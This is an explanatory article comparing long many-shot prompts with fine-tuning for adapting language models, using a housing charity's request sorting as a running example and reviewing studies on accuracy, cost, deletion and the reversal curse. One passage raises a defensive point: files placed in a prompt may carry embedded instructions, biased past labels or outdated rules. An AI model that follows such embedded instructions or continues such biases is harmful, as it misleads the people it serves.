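# Long prompts as an alternative to fine-tuning for specialised tasks, and the safety questions they raise

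## What a prompt and a fine-tuned model each do with domain data

Long prompts and fine-tuning are two ways to adapt a large language model to a specialised task. A large language model is trained on a vast body of text to predict how a text continues, which lets it answer questions, summarise documents or sort messages. But it lacks information specific to one office, such as the categories the office uses for its mail or the rules in its handbook. Fine-tuning trains the model further on this material. A long prompt instead includes the material in the text the model receives before it answers, and leaves the model unchanged.

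For years, models could read only short texts, so prompting was an option only for people with very little material. Models can now read much longer texts, and Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, describe prompts that hold whole datasets as a "potential alternative to finetuning". Google Cloud's *Long context* advises developers to start by "just putting all of the tokens into the context window", where earlier practice was to trim the text first. Google has a commercial interest in this advice because it sells models with long windows, but experiments can test the idea behind it.

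Suppose a housing charity has 1,000 past requests from people with housing problems. Its staff have filed each one under one of 40 categories, such as rent arrears, eviction notice or damp. The charity also has a policy manual on whom it can help and how. It wants a model that puts each new request in the right category and answers questions in line with the manual, and it employs no engineers.

### The working parts

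Models read text in tokens, and providers bill by the token. A token can be a single character, a whole word or part of a long word. For Google's Gemini models, 100 tokens are about 60 to 80 English words, according to Google's *Understand and count tokens*. Three quarters of a word per token is a fair rule of thumb. One of the charity's requests, together with its category, takes up about 150 tokens, so all 1,000 come to about 150,000 tokens, or some 110,000 words. That is about 375 pages, based on the figure of 500 pages for 200,000 tokens in Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*

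The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take into account at once. The instructions, examples, manual and new request must all fit inside it, and in most models the answer must fit too.

In-context learning means doing a new task from material in the prompt while the model's weights stay the same. The weights are the numbers inside the model, often many billions of them, that are set during training. A demonstration is a worked example in the prompt, with an input and the desired output. The charity's prompt might start with a one-line instruction, followed by 1,000 requests, each with its category underneath, and then a new request with its category left blank. The model fills the blank by continuing the pattern. Researchers call a prompt zero-shot if it has no demonstrations, few-shot if it has a handful, and many-shot if it has hundreds or thousands.

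Fine-tuning uses the same 1,000 pairs to change the model's weights. A training program gives the model a small batch of requests at a time, compares its predictions with the categories the staff chose, and adjusts each weight slightly to make those categories more probable. After a few passes through the data, the charity has a new set of weights and no longer needs the examples to classify requests.

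LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources. A model's weights are stored in large tables of numbers called matrices. LoRA leaves the original matrix unchanged and trains two thin matrices, whose product is added to the original. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers, while two thin matrices of width 8 hold 65,536 in total, or 1/256 as many.

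Retrieval keeps prompts short by searching a collection for each question and putting only the best matches into the prompt. Anthropic tells its customers that "projects" in its Claude app work this way. The charity could keep its 1,000 requests in a database and show the model the twenty most similar to each new request. The search can be quite crude. BM25, one of the two methods that Bertsch and colleagues tried, ranks texts by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight.

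The last part is the key-value cache. As a model reads a prompt, it computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value, which it later uses to find and draw on the earlier text. If the provider stores these lists, the model can answer a second question about the same material without rereading it. This works only if the second prompt begins with exactly the same text as the first, so the charity would put its examples at the top and the new request at the bottom. Caching works badly with retrieval, because retrieval assembles different examples for each question and the model has to read each set afresh.

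### Two routes from data to answer

Let D be the domain data, x the new request, y the answer and W the model's weights. The two routes are then:

- **Prompt:** predict from p(y | D, x; W). The weights W never change, and D is present every time.
- **Fine-tuning:** first compute new weights W′ from W and D, then predict from p(y | x; W′). After training, D plays no further part.

Fine-tuning usually searches for the weights W′ that maximise the sum of log p(yᵢ | xᵢ; W′) over all the pairs in D. Prompting can use the same information, but the model processes it as text that it can look up when it answers. Fine-tuning processes the information beforehand and uses it to change the weights that the model applies to every input.

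Lee, Sohn and Lee (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning*, derived exact results for both prompting and fine-tuning in a toy model, a single layer of simplified attention (attention is the operation by which a language model relates one part of a text to another). The model predicts a number y from a list x of d numbers. In each task, y equals θᵀx plus random noise, where θ is a hidden list of d coefficients specific to that task. The researchers first train the model on many tasks whose coefficients average zero. With no examples in the prompt, the trained model has no information about θ and predicts zero for every x. Its expected squared error is σ² + θᵀΣθ, where Σ describes how the inputs vary. The first term, σ², is the variance of the noise, which no method can remove. The second, θᵀΣθ, is the part of y's variation that depends on x, which the model misses entirely.

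As the number of examples in the prompt grows, the error falls towards σ², provided the model also saw long prompts during pretraining. Fine-tuning on one particular task also brings the error down to σ², with no examples in the prompt. In the ideal case, the two methods reach the same accuracy.

In the noiseless version of the toy model, a prompt with between 1 and d − 2 examples does worse than a prompt with none. When fine-tuning adjusts every weight in the layer for prediction without examples, the model loses its ability to learn from a prompt. Even with unlimited examples, its error rises back to σ² + θᵀΣθ on the very task it was fine-tuned for. Lee and colleagues found a compromise, training only the value matrix, the part of the layer that determines what content passes from one position to another. For d = 16, this leaves 10% of the avoidable error when the prompt has no examples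 and 0.25% when it has very many.

Unlike the toy model, a real language model has already learned a good deal about what "eviction" means and could sort many of the charity's requests from the category names alone. The formulas therefore can't predict the charity's results. But Lee and colleagues report experiments on real datasets that point in the same direction as the formulas, so a charity that fine-tunes a model for sorting may still make it worse at picking up anything else from a prompt.

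### Cost per question, updating and deletion

A prompted model processes 150,000 tokens of examples to sort a request of 150 tokens or less. At the list prices in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, that costs $1.20 a question, or 3 cents when the examples come from the cache. A fine-tuned model reads only the new request, so each question is cheap after the one-time cost of training. Caching narrows the gap without closing it, because the model must still relate every new token to the whole stored text. For that reason, Bertsch and colleagues suggest that an organisation which cares most about cost per question may do better to fine-tune on 4,096 examples than to prompt with 1,000. But they also note that running several specialised models can cost more than running one general model with several prompts. The cheaper option depends on volume, so a charity with twenty requests a day and a bank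 with twenty thousand an hour could reasonably choose differently.

A prompt is easier to update than a fine-tuned model. If the charity splits "repairs" into "repairs: urgent" and "repairs: other", someone relabels the affected examples, and the next answer reflects the change. A fine-tuned model needs another round of training. Fine-tuning also ties the charity to the model it started from, whereas a prompt is a text file that the charity can use with next year's model, though it would be wise to test the prompt again first.

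The two approaches differ most in how they handle deletion. If a former client asks the charity to erase her request, a member of staff can find its 150 tokens in the prompt and delete them, and no later answer can draw on them. In a fine-tuned model, her request and the other 999 each changed a great many weights by tiny amounts, so there is no single place to delete it from. The sure way to remove it is to discard the new weights and retrain from the original ones without her request. LoRA keeps the original weights, and retraining with it takes fairly little compute, but someone has to do it for each client who asks.

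However, the prompt has its own privacy problem, because it gives the model 1,000 people's troubles with every question, and the model may quote from them. Copies can also remain after the prompt is edited, since Anthropic by default keeps data from its Fable models for 30 days for safety monitoring.

### How large windows have become

GPT-3, the OpenAI model that made in-context learning widely known in 2020, had a context window of about 2,000 tokens, enough for 13 of the charity's requests. The original Llama 2 of 2023, one of the models Bertsch and colleagues tested, had 4,000 tokens, still too few for one example from each of the 40 categories. Other developers extended its window to 32,000 and then 80,000. In 2024 Google presented Gemini 1.5 Pro with up to one million, according to TechTarget's *What Google Gemini AI updates mean for software developers*. Other companies took longer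 to reach that size. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from late 2025, had 400,000, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.2 ‘Garlic’ with 400K Context Window for Enterprise Coding*.

The leading models of late 2026 all have context windows of about a million tokens. The independent tester Artificial Analysis lists one million for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, the same figure Anthropic gives for the previous version in *Claude Fable 5.1*. GPT-6.2 Astra has 1,050,000, of which the prompt can fill at most 922,000, according to the software directory TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the same numbers for that model's predecessor. The Gemini 4 models take 1,048,576 tokens, input and output combined, according to AI Toolbox (2026), which is consistent with the "1 million or more" in Google's *Long context*.

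The charity's examples would fill about a sixth of what GPT-6.2 Astra accepts as input, leaving room for a manual of well over a thousand pages. These limits apply to software that calls the models directly, and chat apps can be stricter. The 1,000 requests would not fit in the Gemini app on a free plan or the cheapest paid plan, which AI Toolbox reports are limited to 32,000 and 128,000 tokens respectively.

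### Four premises and a safety question

A long prompt can replace fine-tuning only if the domain data fits in the context window, but fitting is not enough. The claim that long prompts can do this depends on four premises, and any one of them could be false even if the other three are true.

1. **Examples in a prompt teach a task as well as training does.** The charity depends on this for sorting. Its staff have a feel for where "rent arrears" ends and "risk of eviction" begins, and nobody has ever written it down; the model has to gather it from their past decisions.
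2. **Documents in a prompt teach new knowledge.** The manual calls for more than looking things up. A client's case may turn on a rule in one chapter and an exception in another, and the model has to put the two together.
3. **Accuracy and cost hold up as prompts grow.** A model may accept 150,000 tokens and still make poor use of those in the middle, or take so long over them that staff give up waiting.
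4. **People without engineers can do it.** Writing a prompt takes no training run, and fine-tuning is getting harder to buy in any case, now that the documentation menu on OpenAI's *GPT-6.2* page has it under "Legacy APIs". But somebody must still choose the examples and find out how often the answers are wrong.

A charity that only wants to sort its mail doesn't need the second premise. The fourth premise may matter more to it than the first, because a prompt is still the better tool for an office that can't fine-tune a model, even if prompting is slightly less accurate than fine-tuning.

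Whatever is in the prompt shapes the output, which makes the prompt route work but also raises the safety question. In *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI tells developers that GPT-6 Astra follows long instructions better than earlier models did but "can also be more sensitive to information in context", and it strongly recommends auditing the files the model can read for instructions that could influence its behaviour. The charity's 375 pages could contain a good deal that nobody meant to teach. A former employee may have filed requests from people with foreign names under less urgent categories, the manual may still contain a rule that the government repealed two years ago, and an angry client's message may be full of abuse. The model cannot reliably distinguish these patterns from the ones the charity wants it to continue.

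Fine-tuning on the same requests would not avoid the problem, because the model would learn the former employee's habit and no one could read it in the weights. When the requests are in a prompt, someone can still find the habit by going through all 1,000 and comparing the names with the categories.

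## Learning a task from hundreds of examples in the prompt

The first premise is that a model learns a task as well from examples in its prompt as from training on them. Bertsch and colleagues tested this by using the same labelled data both ways. In five of their six datasets, the model sorts short texts into categories, much as the charity sorts its mail. TREC and TREC-fine contain the same questions, which the model sorts by the kind of answer they call for, using 6 broad categories in TREC and 50 narrow ones in TREC-fine. NLU contains remarks to a digital assistant (68 categories), Banking-77 contains bank customers' queries (77), and Clinic-150 contains requests on topics from credit scores to meals (151). The sixth dataset, SAMSum, pairs chat conversations with short summaries.

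Most of the tests used small models with about 7 billion weights: three versions of Llama 2 with context windows of 4,000, 32,000 and 80,000 tokens, plus Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. The researchers drew demonstrations at random, averaged results over ten shuffles, and scored the answers on 250 test texts per dataset. They blocked any output that wasn't a valid category name. The charity generally couldn't do that with a model it reaches over the internet, but without the block the trends were similar and accuracy was only somewhat lower.

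### From 10 demonstrations to 2,000

On the 80,000-token Llama 2, going from 10 demonstrations to 1,000 raised average accuracy across the five sorting datasets by 36.8 percentage points. On Banking-77, the original Llama 2 had room for about 100 demonstrations and got at best 56% of the queries right, while the 80,000-token version got 88%.

Tasks with more categories tend to need more demonstrations. Bertsch and colleagues looked for the smallest number that gave 95% of a model's best accuracy. Llama 2 with an 80,000-token context window needed 75 on TREC, 750 on Banking-77 and 1,000 on Clinic-150. By that measure, the charity's 1,000 requests in 40 categories should be enough. But its requests are about six times as long as the texts in these datasets, and all 1,000 would not have fitted into the context window of any of the five small models.

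SAMSum's demonstrations, at 168 tokens each, are closer in length to the charity's requests. The summaries kept improving slightly up to at least 250 demonstrations. On a 100-point scale of similarity to summaries written by people, the original Llama 2 reached 79.8 at best and the 80,000-token version reached 81.2.

When a prompt has room for only a few demonstrations, the choice of demonstrations matters a great deal. On Banking-77, accuracy was 51.5 points higher with a single demonstration chosen by BM25, the word-matching search, than with a single random one. With 1,500 demonstrations, the advantage fell to 4.9 points. In the longest prompts, a fixed random set was at most 5 points less accurate than a selected one on any dataset, and the provider can cache a fixed set.

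### Against fine-tuning on the same data

Bertsch and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 with LoRA and, separately, by adjusting all its weights. When examples were scarce, prompting generally beat LoRA, and on most datasets LoRA never matched the best long prompt, even with more examples. Full fine-tuning gave the highest accuracy on most datasets, but only with far more examples than the prompt could hold. On Clinic-150, neither form of fine-tuning beat prompting with the same number of examples. The researchers suspect that a task with so many categories needs more training data.

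The researchers fine-tuned for 30 passes through the data and kept whichever version of the model scored highest on the test texts themselves. They acknowledge that this gives fine-tuning an unfair advantage, which makes the prompts' good results more convincing. But the researchers searched for good training settings on only one dataset and left out methods designed for fine-tuning on very little data, so a specialist might have got more out of the same examples.

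Xiao, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on the same five datasets with a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, in *Efficient Many-Shot In-Context Learning with Dynamic Block-Sparse Attention*. Their prompts held 90,000 tokens, or between 2,400 and 3,450 demonstrations. They fine-tuned the model with LoRA on the same demonstrations, and then on each dataset's full training set of roughly 5,000 to 20,000 examples.

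| Dataset | Categories | Fixed long prompt | LoRA, same examples | LoRA, whole training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 6 | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| TREC-fine | 50 | 88% | 83% | 89% |
| NLU | 68 | 89% | 82% | 87% |
| Banking-77 | 77 | 91% | 81% | 91% |
| Clinic-150 | 151 | 92% | 74% | 89% |

With six categories, prompting and LoRA performed equally well. With 151, prompting scored 18 points higher when both methods had the same amount of data, and 3 points higher when LoRA had the whole training set. However, Xiao and colleagues did not test full fine-tuning, which was the stronger form of fine-tuning in the earlier experiments.

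### Looking up similar cases

A model could use 1,000 sorted requests in at least two ways. It could work out a general rule for each category from all the examples together, or find the few requests most like the new one and reuse their labels. Bertsch and colleagues argue that the models they tested mostly did the second.

They tested this by restricting attention between the demonstrations. Normally a model can attend to all the earlier demonstrations as it processes each one. The researchers divided the demonstrations into blocks and let each block attend only to itself, the two blocks before it and the very first block, which was included because models of this kind work badly if they can't attend to the start of a text. The new request could still attend to every demonstration. If the model were building up a rule as it read by comparing examples thousands of tokens apart, the restriction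 should have ruined its performance.

On Banking-77, when demonstrations could attend only to others in the same block of 50, the model kept about 95% of the accuracy it had with full attention. Accuracy fell close to zero with blocks of fewer than ten, so each demonstration does need some others for context. Once blocks had about ten demonstrations each, adding more blocks of the same size raised accuracy sharply, even though no demonstration gained any context. The extra demonstrations seem to help mainly by making it more likely that the prompt contains a close match.

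The model might still combine all the demonstrations when it processes the new request. Zou, Khalifa and Wang (2024), in *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation*, largely ruled this out. They gave two models of about 70 billion weights only the 10% of demonstrations most similar to each request. On Banking-77 and Clinic-150, the models did nearly as well as with the full set, and the results converged at 64,000 tokens. When the researchers removed that 10% and kept the rest, accuracy fell markedly at every length.

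This helps the charity because, if a request goes to the wrong category, someone can look for similar requests in the prompt and check how staff filed them. But a model can make mistakes even when the answer is in the prompt. When Bertsch and colleagues put the test texts themselves into the prompt with the right labels, the long-window models got one or two in a hundred wrong.

The order of the demonstrations matters less as their number grows. With 1,000 in the prompt, reshuffling them changed less than half as many answers as it did with ten. But grouping 1,169 demonstrations by category lowered the 32,000-token Llama 2's accuracy on Clinic-150 by 25.7 points. Like the results with blocks, this suggests that a demonstration needs examples with different labels close by. A filing system may well export its records category by category, so the charity should shuffle them before pasting them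 into a prompt.

### Tasks where a similar example is not enough

If models mostly look things up, long prompts should help less with tasks where the nearest example doesn't contain the answer. Zou and colleagues built a benchmark, ManyICLBench, around this distinction. For each task they removed the 10% of demonstrations least similar to the question and recorded the score, then did the same with the 10% most similar. They divided the first score by the second and averaged over seven prompt lengths l, from 1,000 to 64,000 tokens:

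ratio = (1/7) × the sum over l of score(without least similar, l) / score(without most similar, l)

A ratio well above 1 means the model depends on close matches. The sorting tasks had high ratios, although the ratio was lower for one that involved relations between speakers in a dialogue. Mathematics, summarisation and most reasoning tasks had ratios close to 1. The researchers call the first group "similar-sample" tasks and the second "all-sample" tasks, because they think the second group requires the model to learn from all the examples together.

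They then ran 12 models on both groups. On similar-sample tasks, the average score of Qwen2 72B rose from 36 at 1,000 tokens to 78 at 64,000, and stayed there at 128,000. Llama 3.1 70B also reached 78 at 64,000 tokens but dropped to 66 at 128,000. Results were worse on all-sample tasks, where many models' scores were falling by 16,000 tokens. Llama 3.1 70B held steady for longer, scoring 53 at 1,000 tokens and 56 at 16,000, but fell to 19 at 128,000. At that length it repeated itself in loops and got simple sums wrong. For example, it answered that there are 42 ways to choose two things from nine, though it had correctly answered 36 when the prompt was shorter.

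A ratio of 1 is expected if a task needs every example or if it needs none, so the ratio alone doesn't justify the name "all-sample". When Zou and colleagues filled prompts with repeated demonstrations instead of new ones, some all-sample tasks did about as well. Even Qwen2 72B, which coped with long prompts, gained only 3 points on these tasks between 1,000 and 16,000 tokens. For many of them, the model may already do the task as well as it is going to, and more examples may only lengthen the prompt.

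Other experiments had similar results. *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet* (2025) reports that Gemini 1.5 Pro did no better on mathematics and science questions with 250 or 400 demonstrations than with a few, and that it got the answer format wrong more often. Upasani, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting*, tested Llama 3.3 70B on a range of tasks. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, four demonstrations raised accuracy from 39% to 94%, and adding 28 more did not improve it further. Such a large gain from so few examples suggests that the model already had the scientific knowledge and needed examples of how to present its answer. English-to-German translation improved by only 3 points on a 100-point scale with 32 demonstrations.

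### Whether the pattern holds on newer models

Adding more examples to the prompt largely keeps improving accuracy when the task is to sort text into many categories. Upasani and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on Banking-77, which has 77 categories, and found that accuracy rose until the prompt held 50 to 70 examples per category. That is 3,850 to 5,390 examples, enough to fill the model's 128,000-token window. Randomly reordering the examples changed accuracy by 2 to 3%. Llama 3.3 70B did better with few examples, but the 8B model caught up as the prompt grew, and the 70B model lost some accuracy in the longest prompts.

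Their results on choosing demonstrations differ from those of Bertsch and colleagues. The best prompt held only 77 demonstrations, the ones most similar to the query, and adding more similar ones made it worse. When the researchers took an equal number of similar examples from every category, accuracy fell from 83% with one per category to 67% with 70. They attribute the drop to redundancy among near-duplicate examples. The earlier experiments may have avoided this problem because BM25 ran out of texts that shared words with the query and filled the remaining places at random.

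Tasks with few categories need far fewer examples. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), a study of detecting illicit advertising, found that 16 to 32 demonstrations were enough for two categories. With more categories, accuracy kept rising as demonstrations were added, without clearly levelling off. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis, 2026) tested small open models on judging whether one sentence follows from another, a task with two or three possible answers. A few representative examples worked as well as larger numbers, or better.

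More capable models also seem to level off sooner. Bertsch and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B between 50 and 3,000 demonstrations from Clinic-150, and both levelled off early. Part of their gain came from learning which category names exist. *MatheMagic* (2025) used arithmetic with altered rules, so that models could not rely on what they already knew. GPT-5 improved steadily up to about 32 examples and then stopped, while Llama 3 8B never got far above 30% and dropped sharply after 128 examples.

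The hardest tasks for prompting are those whose rule the model can't guess from the words. *MachineLearningLM* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used tables of data from finance, medicine and other fields and left out the column names, so that only the statistical pattern remained. According to the paper, language models typically stop gaining accuracy early on standard machine-learning tasks like these, often after a handful of examples. If the charity's categories were meaningless codes, such as A17 and B4, its task would be a little closer to these.

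Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, compared the two methods on invented languages, each a set of symbol strings generated by a grammar. They gave 18 open models up to 1,024 example strings, either in a prompt or through fine-tuning. A model passed if it gave correct new strings a higher probability than strings with a few symbols changed. Fine-tuning did better on new strings from the same language, though a few models came close with prompting. On strings from other languages, the two methods did equally well, and both worked only when the language was similar to the one the model had learned. Prompting results also varied a lot between models and depended on which symbols the language used.

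Looking up similar examples helps little with grammars, because a string with one wrong symbol closely resembles many correct ones. That may be why fine-tuning did better than prompting on grammars but worse on Clinic-150. Ghosh and colleagues also attribute some earlier disagreements to unequal conditions. Several studies that favoured prompting had fine-tuned for only one to five passes through the data, while Ghosh and colleagues allowed up to 50. Bertsch and colleagues allowed 30, so this criticism doesn't apply to them. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that prompting did well in that study because the model kept a general understanding of language that fine-tuning partly erases.

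There is also some evidence that adding more examples to a prompt can reduce performance. *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025) reports that four small base models improved with the first examples and then got worse, with a sharp drop past 900 examples. Fine-tuning kept improving as the data grew. Bertsch and colleagues had seen no such decline on nearly all their datasets, so 1,000 examples may help or hurt depending on the model and the task. The charity would have to test several prompt lengths on requests it has already sorted.

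None of these experiments includes the leading models of late 2026. The newest model tested is GPT-5, and the direct comparisons with fine-tuning all use open models with 13 billion weights or fewer. The premise therefore has good support when a small model sorts texts into many meaningful categories using a few thousand examples. For the strongest models, the open question may instead be whether they need hundreds of examples at all.

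### Fine-tuning a model to use its prompt

An organisation could also do both: fine-tune on the examples it has and put newer ones in the prompt. The difficulty is that ordinary fine-tuning can damage a model's ability to learn from a prompt. Lee and colleagues proved this for their toy model, and their formulas show how it happens. Before fine-tuning, the model's prediction for a new input x, given n examples, is approximately

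ŷ = (s₁y₁ + … + sₙyₙ) / (n + 1), where sᵢ = xᵢᵀΣ⁻¹x

The number sᵢ measures how closely the input of example i matches the new one, so the model is adding up the known answers and giving more weight to the closer matches. Full fine-tuning on a task with coefficients θ₀ replaces this with

ŷ = [θ₀ᵀx + (θ₀ᵀx₁ + y₁/w) + … + (θ₀ᵀxₙ + yₙ/w)] / (n + 1)

where w is a positive constant. With no examples, this reduces to θ₀ᵀx, the best possible prediction. But the comparison between the examples and the new input has gone. With 100 examples in the prompt, the correct term θ₀ᵀx makes up only one part in 101 of the average, and the other terms have nothing to do with x. They tend to cancel out, so the prediction drifts towards zero.

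A real model showed a milder form of the same problem. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 3B to answer humanities questions without examples in the prompt. The model got better at this but worse at answering the same kind of question when the prompt included seven examples. Training only the value matrix, the remedy from their theory, avoided the loss. Including prompts with examples in the training improved the model's use of examples in the humanities but worsened it in science and engineering, as the theory predicts.

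*Contrast Matters* (Malu, Malu and colleagues, 2026) examines training with examples in the prompt more closely. Each training item combines an input x and its correct output y with a few other labelled examples C, and training maximises log p(y | C, x) instead of log p(y | x). The aim is a model that has learned the task in its weights and can still use a relevant new example. The paper tests this on translation, turning questions into database queries, and converting requests in several languages into structured commands, using four open models with 1 to 8 billion weights.

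The results depended on which examples were put in the prompts during fine-tuning. With random examples, the model learned to mostly ignore them. It translated about equally well whether or not the prompt contained a close match to the sentence being translated, and when there was a match, it did worse than a model fine-tuned without examples in its prompts. With examples similar to the sentence being translated, the model used close matches well but did worse when there were none, because it had learned less about how to translate and was more likely to copy from the examples.

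To measure copying, the researchers put a paraphrase of the new input among the examples and then swapped the examples' answers. A model that matches inputs would give the answer now paired with the paraphrase. Models trained on similar examples more often copied one of the other answers. Malu and colleagues call this a stress test because no real prompt would look like this. But for the charity, a comparable error would be to give a new client the category of whichever old request happened to be in the prompt.

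Their remedy is to train on a mix of prompts. Some contain only random examples, some only similar ones, and some a single similar example among random ones. They also added paraphrases of the input, with the right answer, to some prompts. The resulting model was among the best at every level of similarity on nearly all the tasks. However, each test prompt had only five examples, so the tests don't show whether the method works with hundreds.

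Dong and colleagues generated about three million artificial prediction tasks and used LoRA to train Qwen2.5 7B on prompts with up to 1,024 examples each. The model's accuracy on real tables it had never seen kept rising from 8 examples to 1,024, and with many examples it beat GPT-5-mini by about 15% on average. It also kept its general knowledge, scoring 75% on MMLU, a broad exam for language models. So the early levelling-off in accuracy that Dong and colleagues describe in other language models is not a fixed limit of prompting, at least for tables. A developer could do this kind of training once, and an organisation like the charity would then only have to write the prompt.

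## Drawing inferences from new facts

The second premise is that a model can acquire new knowledge from documents in its prompt. Suppose the charity's manual contains the sentence "The Winter Fund pays for emergency boiler repairs." A client who has never heard of the fund will ask who can help with a broken boiler, so the model has to go from the repair to the fund, the reverse of the manual's order. Other questions require combining two sentences. If one chapter counts lodgers as tenants and another lets tenants apply to the fund, then lodgers can apply, even if no page says so.

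A model with the boiler sentence in its prompt can easily answer the client's question, but a model fine-tuned on that sentence often can't.

### The reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named and measured this failure in *The Reversal Curse*. They invented celebrities, so that none could have appeared in a model's original training data, and described each in one sentence, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". For 30 of the celebrities the name always came first, and for another 30 the description did. A third group of 30 appeared in both orders, in separate documents, as a hint that such facts can be reversed. Each fact had 30 wordings per order.

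The researchers fine-tuned the 175-billion-weight version of GPT-3 on all of this. When a question followed the order of the training sentence, the model produced the right name 96.7% of the time and the right description 50% of the time. When the question reversed that order, accuracy was 0.1% or lower. Given a description, the model assigned the correct name about the same probability as a random one. A larger dataset, other training settings and a different model family made no difference. But when the prompt contained the statement itself, GPT-3 models of four sizes reversed it between 97% and 100% of the time.

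The shorthand "A is B, so B is A" is not always valid, because every dog is a mammal but not every mammal is a dog. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) therefore defines a reversal by the inverse relation, such as from "A is the parent of B" to "B is the child of A". A model that only swapped the two names would be making a different mistake from one that failed to infer the inverse.

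Berglund and colleagues also found signs of the curse in facts that GPT-4 learned in its original training. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it named the celebrity 33% of the time, even with ten attempts. This is probably because most texts about Tom Cruise's mother, for example, mention him first. Nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly what GPT-4 was trained on, so this is weaker evidence than the results for invented celebrities.

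### The same facts by both routes

In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) put whole datasets of made-up facts, rather than a single statement, into the prompt of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. They compared the results with fine-tuning the same model on the same data. To score an answer, they checked which of several candidates the model assigned the highest probability, without showing it the list.

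The first test used Berglund's celebrities. Given a description, the model had to prefer the right name to three wrong ones. It scored nearly perfectly with the dataset in the prompt, but close to zero after fine-tuning. Random guessing would have scored 25%, so the fine-tuned model was systematically favouring wrong answers. Whatever the question, it always preferred names that had come after a description during training, and the correct names had only appeared before their descriptions.

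This bias makes the near-zero score look worse than simple ignorance would. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) repeated the experiment on the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash. To guard against the bias, they also trained the model to output random names from the dataset, so that every name had been an answer at some point. The fine-tuned model still failed completely, even with 16 attempts at each question, and prompting remained the strongest method.

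Lampinen and colleagues found that prompting beat fine-tuning by a smaller margin on comparisons between nonsense things, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". There were 100 of these, each repeated with ten different openings, and the model had to choose between "glon are less dangerous than femp" and "glon are more dangerous than femp". The nonsense words may explain the smaller margin, since prompting also became considerably less accurate on the celebrity dataset when the researchers gave the celebrities nonsense names. A manual in ordinary English should be less affected.

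The third dataset had 69 syllogisms. For example, given "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", the model had to conclude that all troff are yomp, and prefer that to five other statements built from "all", "some" and "no". Fine-tuning gave better results than chance, perhaps because word association is enough for the easiest forms of syllogism. Word association isn't enough for most forms, and prompting gave much better results than fine-tuning.

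Lampinen and colleagues' largest test was closer to a real manual. They took a hierarchy of 110 categories of animals and objects, replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives with invented words, and spread the facts over 2,200 short encyclopedia-style documents. Dogs became "gruds", mammals "abmes" and warm-blooded "rony". The wrong answers were hard to spot because each was true of something else in the hierarchy. The prompt had a small advantage over fine-tuning for reworded facts and a larger one for reversals and syllogisms.

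The prompt brought almost no improvement on held-out categories, where the documents gave only the parent category and the model had to infer everything else. This is worrying for the charity because manuals routinely rely on this kind of inference. A page might state once that a houseboat mooring counts as a tenancy and leave the reader to apply every rule about tenancies.

Three other findings limit how far the prompt's advantage goes:

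- **Interference.** On the largest datasets, the researchers put only a random eighth of the documents in the prompt, because the model got confused as the prompt grew. The documents repeated many facts, so the cut did little harm. A manual that states each rule once can't lose seven pages in eight.
- **Model size.** With the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, prompting did worse than plain fine-tuning on some of the hierarchy tests, including syllogisms.
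- **Connected facts.** Fine-tuning did manage some reversals in the hierarchy. If the training documents also mention that eagles have wings, the model has a second way of connecting eagles with birds.

### One fact, step by step

Daphne Barrington's film shows where the two routes part. Call her name A and "the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" B.

1. During fine-tuning, the model reads A and predicts B. Training adjusts the weights to raise log p(B | A).
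2. The adjustment changes what the model computes when it reads A, so that B becomes a likely continuation. Nothing in this step depends on p(A | B), so nothing pushes that probability up.
3. A user asks who directed *A Journey Through Time*. The model now reads B and needs A, but its training has strengthened only the link from A to B.
4. With the sentence in the prompt, the model reads A and B before it reaches the question. Attention can match the film in the question with the film in the sentence, and the name is right beside it. From its original training, the model already knows how to turn such a sentence round.

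Berglund and colleagues call the training update in the second step "myopic". They offer this only as a sketch, but *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves something similar for a one-layer model. That model's knowledge amounts to a table of scores with a block for each kind of link: A to B, B to A, A to A and B to B. Training on forward facts writes the correct pairs into the A-to-B block. In the B-to-A block, every possible answer ends up with the same score, so the model has no basis for choosing among them.

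Their remedy is to add sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice". These contain no information about who is married to whom, but they force the model to fill the A-to-A and B-to-B blocks. This kind of training tends towards the simplest table that fits the data, and the simplest table that fits all three blocks also has the right pairs in the fourth. On a real model with a billion weights, the extra sentences raised accuracy on reversals from near zero to about 50%.

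A model may therefore have the knowledge and skills an inference requires and still fail to make it. Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025), in *Latent learning*, trained small models from scratch on invented facts and tested each ability separately. The models could recall a fact in its original direction and could reverse a fact given in the prompt, but they scored close to zero when asked to reverse a fact from memory. They could reverse it when the researchers put the original training document in the prompt, among a few irrelevant ones.

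That suggests repairing a fine-tuned model by retrieving the relevant page of the manual for each question. But in this experiment the researchers picked the right document themselves, and a real search can miss it. The models also needed training texts that contained a fact together with its reverse. Without such texts, the retrieved document raised accuracy on reversals to only about 12%.

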